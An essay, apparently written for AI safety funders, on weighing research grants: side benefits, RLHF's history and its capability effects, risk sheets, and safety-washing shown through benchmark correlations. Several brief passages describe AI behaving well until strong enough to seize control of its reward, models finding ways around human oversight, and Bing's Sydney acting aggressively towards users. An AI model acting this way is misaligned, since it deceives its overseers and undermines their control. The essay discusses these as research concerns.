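To make a *direct funding comparison*, a funder works out whether it could get the same side benefit for less money by funding it separately. The idea comes from *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings people get from helping someone, and "utilons" are units of actual good. Yudkowsky advises a new billionaire to buy good feelings by giving $10,000 to a student who is about to drop out, and to buy status by giving $100,000 to a fashionable prize. The rest should go wherever it's likely to do the most good per dollar, regardless of feelings or status. He recommends splitting the money this way because a donor who tries to get all three from one gift will do badly on each.

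Yudkowsky was writing about donors' motives, and his argument fits research less well in one respect. Donors can buy good feelings with little money because helping one person can feel as good as helping thousands, and he suggests that they need to spend only about 5% as much on those feelings as on doing good. Medical benefits are different because more money keeps buying more of them. But specialisation matters in research too, for the reasons Lewis gave, so a funder may do better with a separate project for each aim.

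The foundation in the earlier example can test this. For $1 million it could have either the brain map, with a 2% chance of a safety payoff and 6 points of expected side benefits, or the theory, with a 3% chance. Suppose the foundation can buy part of a project at the same rate as the whole. It could then spend just enough on ordinary medical research to get 6 points of benefit, and put what's left into theory:

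| Medical research, points per $1 million | Cost of 6 points | Left for theory | Chance of a safety payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.5% |
| 18 | $333,000 | $667,000 | 2% |
| 30 | $200,000 | $800,000 | 2.4% |
| 60 | $100,000 | $900,000 | 2.7% |

If ordinary medical research is worth more than 18 points per $1 million, splitting the money gives the foundation the same medical benefit and a better chance of a safety payoff. Below that, the brain map is better than the split. So for the split to be better, direct medical research has to be more than three times as productive as the brain map, which is plausible if the foundation picks good medical projects but not guaranteed.

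The foundation can make this comparison without deciding how much safety a medical benefit is worth, because a successful split is at least as good as the brain map on both. But it does need a better option for safety than the brain map. If the theory also had a 2% chance of success, the foundation would have to spend the whole $1 million on theory to match the brain map, leaving nothing for medicine. An agenda that is already as good for safety as anything else available is therefore unlikely to lose the comparison with direct funding.

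### Replies to the comparison

One reply is that two aims can share equipment. Suppose a brain-mapping project needs a $600,000 microscope, and the safety and medical analyses cost $200,000 each. Together they cost $1 million, but two separate projects would cost $1.6 million if each had to buy its own microscope. Knowledge in people's heads works in much the same way. A 1978 survey of the European Space Agency's contractors found that about two-thirds of the benefits they reported were in work outside space, and that the largest share came from having more skilled and experienced staff. (Contractors have reason to be generous in such surveys.)

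How much of a shared cost to count against a side benefit depends on whether the funder has already decided that the main project is worth its cost. Mathtech left out the cost of NASA's original research, reasoning that NASA would have done it anyway for its missions. That is sound if the missions justified their own cost. If a brain map is worth funding for safety alone, spending another $50,000 to make the data usable for neurologists could be the cheapest medical grant available. But if the foundation needs the medical benefit to justify the brain map, it has to count the cost of the microscope too. Much of the confusion over spinoffs comes from leaving out shared costs when calculating their value, then using the result to justify the whole project.

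The comparison also assumes that the side benefit could get direct funding. Some research produces public goods, such as open datasets, which anyone can use without using them up. Companies tend to underfund such work because their competitors would benefit too. The NIH results fit this account, since public funding didn't reduce total company patenting. If no medical funder will pay for an open brain map either, a safety grant may be the only way to get one.

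That reply is weaker if the safety foundation could fund the dataset as a medical project, because it could then choose the brains, measurements and research team that suit medicine best. The reply is stronger for a foundation whose rules confine it to AI safety, though another funder might still pay for the medical part. The foundation should also find out why medical funders said no. The dataset may fall into a gap in their programmes, or they may know that it wouldn't be much use.

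The best reply is probably that nobody can name all the benefits of research in advance. Someone in 1980 looking for the cheapest way to get a particular drug might have ignored research on frog embryos. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that Azoulay's team also found that "basic" and "applied" grants led to patents about equally often. A funder who counts only the benefits listed in a proposal will therefore undervalue a lot of research.

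The energy study suggests how large the difference might be. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which draws on an earlier version of the work, Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the Department of Energy's calls for proposals to classes of patent. This let them tell patents in the technologies the department wanted from patents in general. In the abstract of an earlier version, Lanahan and Myers report that it costs much more to bring about patents in a specific technology than patents of any kind. So it costs much more to get one particular result from research than to get something useful.

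Unexpected benefits count in favor of a safety agenda only if they are larger than those of other research. The right comparison is with an open-ended grant in the same field, such as one that lets a good neuroscience laboratory study whatever it likes. Such a grant has no safety payoff, but its researchers can follow up any surprising result without having to explain its relevance to AI. The proponent of a brain map would need a reason to expect more surprises from the map than from the grant, such as a new instrument or a kind of recording that no one has made before.

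### Deductions

Even a side benefit that someone can name will be worth less than it first appears. Four deductions matter most, and proponents often leave out at least one.

If someone else would have paid for the same work, the grant gets credit only for making it happen sooner. Mathematica's study of NASA handled this better than most by estimating how much sooner the four technologies came into use because of NASA, instead of crediting the agency with all their benefits. A neuroscience proposal should include the same kind of estimate, and an easy first step is to look for similar projects that already have funding.

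**Delay.** Hertzfeld found that 87 NASA inventions took an average of 5.2 years to reach commercial use after the contractor was first funded, and some took 15. Major products can take 20 years or more to spread through the economy. In medicine, only 20% of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had contributed to a patent within ten years. Datasets and software tend to produce benefits sooner, because other researchers can use them as soon as they are released.

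**Results that don't hold up.** A brain signal that seems to predict epilepsy in 30 patients may turn out to be noise in 300, just as NASA's 43% return disappeared when Chase repeated its own study. This deduction lowers *a* and *b*, the chances that the side benefits occur, while the other three lower *B*, their value. A funder who has already allowed for failed results in *a* and *b* would count them twice by also subtracting them from *B*.

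If very capable AI arrives soon and is safe, it may deliver the benefit anyway. How much to deduct from the estimated side benefit for this depends on forecasts of AI progress and on whether the work is analysis or data gathering. AI could replace years of analysis quite suddenly, but it would still need measurements from real brains, so good recordings might even become more valuable.

These deductions interact, so a funder can't always just multiply them together. Suppose a treatment would be worth 1 point a year for 20 years, or 20 points in all. Without the grant, another funder would develop it six years later, so the grant can be worth at most 6 points. Advanced AI might then shorten the lead further. With invented probabilities, the result depends heavily on how long the treatment takes to reach patients:

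| When advanced AI could deliver the treatment | Chance | Value if the grant delivers in year 8 | Value if the grant delivers in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too late to matter | 40% | 6 | 6 |
| Year 10 | 30% | 2 | 6 |
| Year 5 | 30% | 0 | 2 |
| Expected value | | 3 | 4.8 |

If there is also a 60% chance that the result holds up, the slower treatment is worth 1.8 points and the faster one about 2.9. Both are more than 85% below the proponent's 20 points. Most of that loss comes from the other funder, so in this example it would be worth calling a few other funders to ask about their plans before spending much time on AI forecasts.

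A direct medical grant needs the same deductions. Its treatment could also arrive late, fail in a larger trial or lose its value because of AI, and medical funders are more likely to be paying for similar work already. If the foundation applies the deductions only to the safety agenda, direct funding will look better than it is. The safety agenda's side benefits may even be worth more if it produces a dataset within two years while the medical grant pays for a drug that takes fifteen.

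## Checking whether the side benefit is a gain in AI capability

Almost everyone would welcome a medical treatment that came out of a failed safety agenda, but many people who fund safety research think AI is already advancing too fast. If the side benefit is a gain in AI capability, the funder may therefore have to subtract it, as *K* in the formula for an agenda's value.

RLHF is the best-documented case. It began as safety research and was later used in ChatGPT, and the researcher who led the work has publicly estimated how much it sped up AI progress.

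### From safety research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote in 2015 about having people judge an AI system's actions, then training it to act in ways they judged highly. He thought this was the simplest plausible way to make a system do what people want, and he began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to do harm. But most researchers he talked to objected instead that collecting so many human judgements would be impractical. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start on the harder problems.

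*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) briefly describes the method's three steps. People compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which attempts people will prefer. They then train the AI system to make attempts that score well with the reward model, which can grade far more attempts than people could.

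Researchers usually assume that people choose with some noise. If the two attempts are really worth *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that someone picks the first is

*P* = e^(β*r*₁) / (e^(β*r*₁) + e^(β*r*₂))

where β measures how reliable the person is. When the first attempt is better by one unit, someone with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time and someone with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time. At a β of zero they might as well toss a coin.

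Christiano's manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people's judgements from the start instead of simulated ones, and the project went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models looked too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. The team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

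OpenAI used RLHF in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and then in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at giving people what they had asked for, which is most of what a customer notices, but it had no more knowledge than the larger one.

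Nearly all leading AI companies still use RLHF or a variant in which an AI model supplies the ratings, according to *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a 2025 post from the software company AE Studio. The companies have also added reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. This newer training gets most of its gains by teaching models to reason longer before they answer. It is meant to make models more capable, and it doesn't need human ratings.

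### The argument over ChatGPT

In an early 2023 post defending his work on RLHF, Christiano argued that safety research usually accounts for only a small part of capability progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed AI up, and work alongside many people who are. He wrote that RLHF in particular wasn't yet very important to companies' revenue, that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems.

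Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He also said he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

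Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. Ordinary users could talk to ChatGPT directly, it was easy to access, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He argued that something else, probably GPT-4, would have made them notice before long. He also doubted Habryka's way of assigning credit, because if every important product, company decision and technical advance gets a figure like $10 billion, the total far exceeds the variation in AI investment that the figures are supposed to explain.

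Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka defined AI investment broadly, including internal spending by companies like Google, and put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that, a figure Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano thought a lasting increase of that size might bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and a single-year increase by less than one week. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed such AI by 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building very advanced AI than most AI investment does.

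Both estimates are for ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one part of it. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit. Taking exactly half, the estimates compare like this:

| Cause | Christiano's estimate | Habryka's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT, at half the credit | 0.5–2 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | |

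Christiano would probably put RLHF's share below half, and he described the figure for his own work as a wild guess. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, but they are still more useful to a funder than a general worry about "dual use" because they show what the disagreement is about.

Within weeks, Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot in its Bing search engine, which soon behaved aggressively towards users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, RLHF had produced a commercially viable product where the next-best method had not. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

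Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on good examples and one trained with RLHF, in which RLHF brought only modest improvements. But Gwern pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves when people try to make it misbehave. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares a great deal about the chatbot's worst answers. RLHF could therefore have increased sales a lot while barely raising test scores, and anyone looking for capability gains only in test scores would have missed that effect.

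### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano's main defence against the charge of acceleration is that RLHF was going to happen anyway. He said the same later in 2023 in an interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. When Dwarkesh Patel asked how he had picked a problem that turned out to matter in practice, Christiano said it wasn't hard to predict and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration".

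Habryka objected that people used this defence selectively. In earlier arguments about RLHF, its supporters had also told him that their work was making a real difference and probably wouldn't happen without them. If a grant gets credit for a method's benefits because nobody else would have developed it, the grant should also get the blame for the method's harms.

Suppose the work brought RLHF forward by *m* months. In the simplest case, its net effect is

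*m* × (safety benefit per month − harm per month)

The work deserves *m* months of both credit and blame, so it deserves neither if *m* is zero and 24 months of each if *m* is 24. The chance that someone else would have done the work affects the size of the result, but not whether it is good or bad.

This is too simple because the benefit and harm per month change over time. Christiano says his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, so the early months probably did little harm, but they may not have done much good either. He had hoped to move on quickly to methods such as debate, but most of that follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have succeeded only with later models. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than they needed to be. On this view, safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and meanwhile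 worked on things that suited smaller models. Christiano calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

It also matters who does the work. Christiano thinks it was good to push companies towards a clean method with a reward that developers can change, because they might otherwise have settled for something cruder. That is a legitimate reason to judge that a grant does more good than harm, provided the proponent can say what a company would have built instead.

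To estimate *m*, a funder can look for other teams working on the same thing. Habryka noted that no other research lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which consisted largely of the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would pretty obviously have built it or something equally good. Habryka didn't count Schulman as independent evidence, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. That standard of independence seems fair, though hard to meet in a small field where everyone knows each other.

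Christiano suggests that a better criticism of the safety researchers of that period is that they helped train language models at all. Amodei and another Anthropic co-founder, Chris Olah, have since confirmed that the safety team Amodei started at OpenAI did some of the work of scaling up models. They thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. So a funder who checked only the proposed method might have missed the larger capability gain, which came from what the team had to build and learn along the way.

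### A smaller case from interpretability

*Induction heads* are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". Anthropic's interpretability researchers described induction heads in detail in 2022 and argued that they explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

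Later that year, a Stanford-led team was looking for a replacement that needed less computation than attention, the part of a standard language model that compares each word with the ones before it. The team used an induction task to find out what existing replacements couldn't do, then designed a new one, H3, to do it. Researchers used similar tests in 2023 to design H3's successor, Hyena, and reported that it matched a standard model's quality with 20% less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

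Safety research clearly contributed something here, but it's hard to say how much. Induction was only one of the tests, and another came from older work on memory in neural networks. The leading language models of the next two years kept using attention, so the harm was probably small. The example matters mainly because it shows that Anthropic's finding could help someone else build a more efficient model without Anthropic having to build one.

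*A rocket interpretability analogy* presents this as a general danger. AI companies can use the same tools that let researchers see inside a network to find where it is inefficient and to judge whether a new design is better. The essay raises the question of whether people would be as keen on the work if they saw themselves as building tools for companies to turn into better products. This is a good question to ask an applicant, but it doesn't tell the funder how likely companies are to use a particular tool.

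### Measuring safety and capability together

Researchers can measure some capability gains before anyone uses their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call the effect of safety research on general capabilities a "capabilities externality". To test for it, they ask researchers to measure how much a method improves performance on its safety goal, such as recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data, and how much it improves something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

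Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer a new model that is safer than the old one but no more capable over one that is equally safe but much more capable. More intelligence could help a model avoid mistakes, but it could also make the model better at doing damage, so its overall effect on safety is unclear. They found that ordinary image classifiers get better at spotting unusual inputs as they become more accurate. But some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate, and a safety funder should prefer those methods.

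They use RLHF as an example of a safety goal with predictable capability gains. Training a model on what users prefer can make it more intelligent, since "users prefer smarter models". Truthfulness is similar, because a model can become more truthful just by getting more questions right. They recommend working on honesty and on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as improving the ratio of safety to capability. This ratio is useful for comparing two versions of one method, but it would be a poor way to rank grants. A method that improves safety very slightly and capability not at all would have an infinite ratio, yet a funder might do more good by supporting one that greatly improves safety and brings AI progress forward by an hour.

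They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities in order to study long-term problems. They say there are already plenty of safety problems to study and that the rest of the field will make models more capable without help. Christiano disagrees, because he thinks researchers need to build systems to learn what goes wrong with them, and that a safety community that avoided everything useful would have trouble putting its own ideas into practice. This is partly a dispute about *p*, since refusing any capability gain makes a safety payoff less likely if the best safety work depends on practical experience.

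### The risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a sheet of 15 questions for researchers to answer about a paper. About half concern how the work would reduce the risk from advanced AI, and most of the rest concern capability. For one question, researchers describe a way the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. For another, they say whether it helps with any of a long list of general goals, including planning, efficiency and carrying out clear instructions.

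They filled in several example sheets themselves, including one for adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. They answer that the method "actually reduces clean accuracy and increases training costs considerably", so it improves safety more than capability. They add that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but they consider this a one-off gain with limited potential. These drawbacks make the method look good on this test, but they are also why most practical image classifiers don't use it.

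Another sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an AI agent behaves morally. To run their experiments faster, the researchers changed a popular software library so that it generated text from GPT-2 more efficiently. According to the sheet, this "contributes to general capabilities research," but the contribution is discounted because other tools offered similar speed-ups, and the box for general goals is left unticked.

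Daniels-Koch and Freedman included a sheet in their paper on RLHF, in which they showed that it matters whom a developer asks for feedback. On a simulated walking task with four artificial teachers, picking the most expert teacher for each question raised the average score from 259 to 890. In answer to the sheet's question about how the work would reduce existential risk, they begin by saying that it "may generically improve our capability to train ML models using human feedback". That is admirably frank, but it describes a capability gain, not a safety benefit. A funder would want to know why better training should make advanced AI less dangerous, and whether AI companies would pay for it themselves.

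Self-assessment like this has limits. Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write the Jiminy Cricket paper, so they were judging their own work with their own test. They seem to have been fairly candid, but an applicant with a grant at stake might be less so. Researchers also choose which capability to measure. In the first RLHF experiments, agents learned to play Atari games, and Atari scores are one of the measures Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest. Agents that learned from people's comparisons usually did no better than agents that learned from the game's own score, so Atari scores would have given little cause for concern.

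The list of general goals would have worked better, because it includes helpfulness as well as following instructions. Anyone filling it in honestly for RLHF in 2017 would have had to tick that box. But a tick doesn't distinguish a gain of an hour from a gain of a month.

A method can also change during the research. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter imagined two researchers, Alice and Bob, who want to show that an AI system might behave well until it can take control of its own reward. Alice's first system is too simple to be convincing, so they reward it for exploring its surroundings. It then behaves well for a long time before seizing control, as they had hoped to show. But they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes a system more capable, which wouldn't appear on a sheet they had filled in for the original plan.

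Another easy check is to ask someone who trains models at an AI company, and has no stake in the grant, whether they would use the result. If they would, the funder should ask what they'd use in its place and how long that alternative would take to develop. The answers give a rough idea of *m*.

### Reasons to welcome capability gains

Many people would count RLHF's usefulness in its favour. Companies need a law or their conscience to make them adopt a safety method that costs them money, but they will adopt one that improves their product without either. Christiano thinks it is unwise to delay AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compares doing so to keeping a tax system needlessly unpleasant in the hope that voters will then reject new taxes.

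He also argues that holding a method back may only delay progress, because people would keep underestimating what AI can do and then invest faster once they found out. He would rather transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since spending that is already high has less room to increase suddenly. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because only those systems will show the problems clearly.

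In 2025, some advocates argued for funding alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) mainly for its commercial value. The British government's case for the Alignment Project rested partly on this argument. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, made a similar case to American policymakers, who he said were newly interested in advanced AI. The version for safety researchers, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, compares alignment to solar power, whose price research and investment cut from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It lists ten papers in which techniques often described as safety measures also improved performance, and calls for government support for neglected alignment research. AE Studio does such research, so it has a stake in the argument.

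A related argument is that profitable safety start-ups train staff, attract investors and build up knowledge that the rest of the industry can use. A funder might accept a modest capability gain in return for these benefits.

Cheap solar panels help the climate because they replace coal. A technique that makes AI more reliable may replace a less reliable one, but it also leads people to use more AI and companies to build larger models. For the comparison with solar power to hold, cheaper panels would also have to increase the demand for coal. The post concedes that the methods it lists are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for aligning superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight. One commenter replied that the argument assumes such systems won't arrive before the better methods do.

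Commercial value is also an odd reason for a charity to fund research. If alignment techniques improve performance in the short term, companies already have a strong incentive to develop them. Public money makes more sense for public goods, or for techniques that companies would want only after someone had shown that they worked.

### Putting weeks into the formula

A funder can calculate *K* by taking the number of days sooner that advanced AI arrives because of a grant and multiplying it by the harm per day. In the earlier example, a piece of pure theory was worth 30 points for $1 million. Suppose a new training method costs the same and has a 3.5% chance of a safety payoff worth 1,000 points. Before *K* is subtracted, the method is worth 35 points, 5 more than the theory. The figures below are invented, and speeding up advanced AI by half a day would be far too high an estimate for most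 grants of this size.

| Effect of advanced AI arriving one day sooner | Value if the grant speeds AI up by half a day | Value if it speeds AI up by two days |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 20 points | 25 | −5 |
| Loses 5 points | 32.5 | 25 |
| No effect | 35 | 35 |
| Gains 10 points | 40 | 55 |

Someone who thinks each day of acceleration does 20 points of harm should prefer the theory if the new method speeds AI up by more than six hours. No estimate of acceleration is nearly that precise, since Christiano and Habryka differed by a factor of four to eight about one of the most closely watched products in history. A funder with this view would do better to choose work with no plausible route to a capability gain than to try to estimate a small one.

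Speeding up AI today may also bring very advanced AI forward by less than the initial speedup. Christiano told Patel that if AI progress slowed by a year, companies would probably recover half to two-thirds of that time later by making the easy improvements they had missed. If the same holds in reverse, a method that speeds AI up by two days today would bring very advanced AI forward by only 16 to 24 hours. Christiano still thought speeding AI up was harmful on balance, partly because time is worth more later, when governments and the public are better prepared.

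Whether *K* is a harm depends on what the funder thinks the extra time is for. Christiano argued that if the time were useful only for more alignment research, alignment research could never do net harm by using some of it up. That seems too strong for a single grant, which could use up a week of the field's time and contribute almost nothing. But he is surely right that the case for delay is much stronger if institutions are also using the time, for example to agree on rules and ways of measuring danger. A funder who expects little from governments, or who thinks people are dying for lack of medicines that AI could discover, may reasonably give *K* a negative value.

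That funder should avoid counting the same benefit twice. If *B* already includes the value of faster medical progress, then *K* should include only the harms of acceleration. The funder should also compare the grant with funding AI progress directly. By Habryka's estimate, companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI in 2023, and anyone who wants AI to advance faster can buy shares in one of them and perhaps make a profit. A safety grant is a roundabout way to add to that spending, even for someone who thinks the spending does good.

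## Recognising ordinary AI research presented as safety research

An applicant can describe almost any improvement to an AI system as a safety improvement, because a system that makes fewer mistakes does less accidental harm. Describing ordinary AI research this way is called *safety-washing*, after "greenwashing". The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the earlier word for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment and saved money on laundry.

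Early discussions of safety-washing were mainly about companies, which might publicise a safety team but give it little power, or adopt whichever idea of safety suited their business. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the word to research as well. They use it for techniques that pass for safety research but improve safety no more than they improve a model's other properties. This can happen without any dishonesty. People often accept a paper as safety research because a famous safety researcher wrote it, when the same paper under other names would look like ordinary capability work. Ren and colleagues also blame public relations and grant applications, since researchers who want safety funding have a reason to describe their work as safety.

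Some people dislike the word "safetywashing". They point out that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody agrees on how to measure progress in AI safety, so the accusation can become a weapon against people who worry about different dangers. A researcher who finds human extinction implausible and works on reducing bias in medical software is making AI safer in the ordinary sense. A funder concerned about catastrophe might turn that project down, but calling the project mislabelled would be unfair.

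### How side benefits help a weak safety case

In the earlier example, a piece of pure theory was worth 30 points per $1 million, all from a 3% chance of a safety payoff. Suppose another team wants $1 million for software that helps companies debug their AI products. Its expected side benefits are worth 32 points, and it does nothing for safety. A safety foundation would normally turn this team down. But if the team claims a 0.5% chance of a safety payoff, the project counts as a safety agenda and scores 37 points, and nobody can show that 0.5% is too high. A foundation that looked only at safety would compare the project's 5 points with the theory's 30.

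Side benefits can also hide a failure. If the software does nothing for safety, the team can still report thousands of satisfied users, and the foundation may renew the grant without learning that the safety idea didn't work. The foundation will probably notice if the theory fails.

Companies can relabel ordinary research as safety research without applying for a grant. Customers want models that follow instructions, so a product team that makes models better at this can call its work alignment. The label may be accurate, as the history of RLHF suggests, but the company would have done the work anyway.

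### Do safety scores just follow capability?

Ren and colleagues tried to find out how much of what people call safety progress is really capability progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. After rescaling each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is

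*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where *z*₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' general scores. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The team then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared the ranking with the one for *C*. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of the results:

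| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
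| Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written tricks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating users' opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model, then announce that the new model was safer.

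A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to how its scores correlate with ordinary accuracy. For example, two tests of image classifiers are both presented as measures of robustness. One uses natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and its scores had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. The other makes tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, and its scores had a −41.8% correlation. So a funder can't tell from the word "robustness" in a proposal which kind of work it would be paying for.

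A strongly negative correlation of −87.5% means that capability predicts the ranking about as well as it does for QuALITY, but more capable models score worse. Scaling up a model can't improve such a score, so the score is useless for the usual kind of safety-washing, but a developer could improve it by releasing a less capable model.

Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how the choice of formula can create the problem. Suppose a model is right a fraction *a* of the time and always states the same confidence, *c*. Its Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is

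(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 100% confidence is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.10. Across the language models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for Brier scores and 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

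Companies have made this kind of mistake with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions omit the information needed to answer them, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others include the answer in the text, and BBQ clearly presented these as a comparison. Scores on this second kind had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet developers including Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

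### Newer models and benchmarks

The models in the 2024 study are now far behind the best ones, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. Newer studies support the general warning but complicate the method.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

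A low correlation with capability doesn't mean that a benchmark measures safety in general, either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data to compare some of the benchmarks that had a low correlation with capability. Scores on the three jailbreak tests were closely correlated with one another, but many of the other benchmarks were almost uncorrelated, so an applicant who improves the score on one of them has improved only one specific behaviour.

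*PropensityBench* (2025) scores models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Models' safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. *PropensityBench* used LMArena as its measure of general capability, but the 2024 study had used the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as one of its two alignment benchmarks.

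The results also depend on how researchers calculate a score and how many models they include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four tests of AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether their actions were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Models' scores on that measure had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores, so whether R-Judge looks like a capability test depends on the measure used.

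That figure of 0.16 was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. The team also saw an apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared once they had 18. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 models, the correlation was at least 0.5, either positive or negative. A funder should therefore give little weight to an applicant's chart of half a dozen models, whatever correlation it shows.

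### Objections to the correlations

Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have often given them more safety training. Scores on a safety benchmark could therefore correlate with capability because safety research worked. One of the 2024 study's researchers accepted much of this in an online discussion, saying that the correlations don't show causes, depend on which models are included, and may not hold for later models or new safety techniques. The researcher saw the correlations as a practical first step in working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways.

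The study's results for base models weaken the objection. These models have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that makes a model a helpful chatbot, so differences in that training can't explain their scores. Among base models, the correlation with capability was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, so later safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

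Another objection is that a property can improve with capability and still matter a great deal. People have good reason to want truthful AI, for example, even if bigger models are more truthful. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't fix. In the formula for an agenda's value, *S* may be large, but the grant adds little to *p* because the improvement would have happened anyway.

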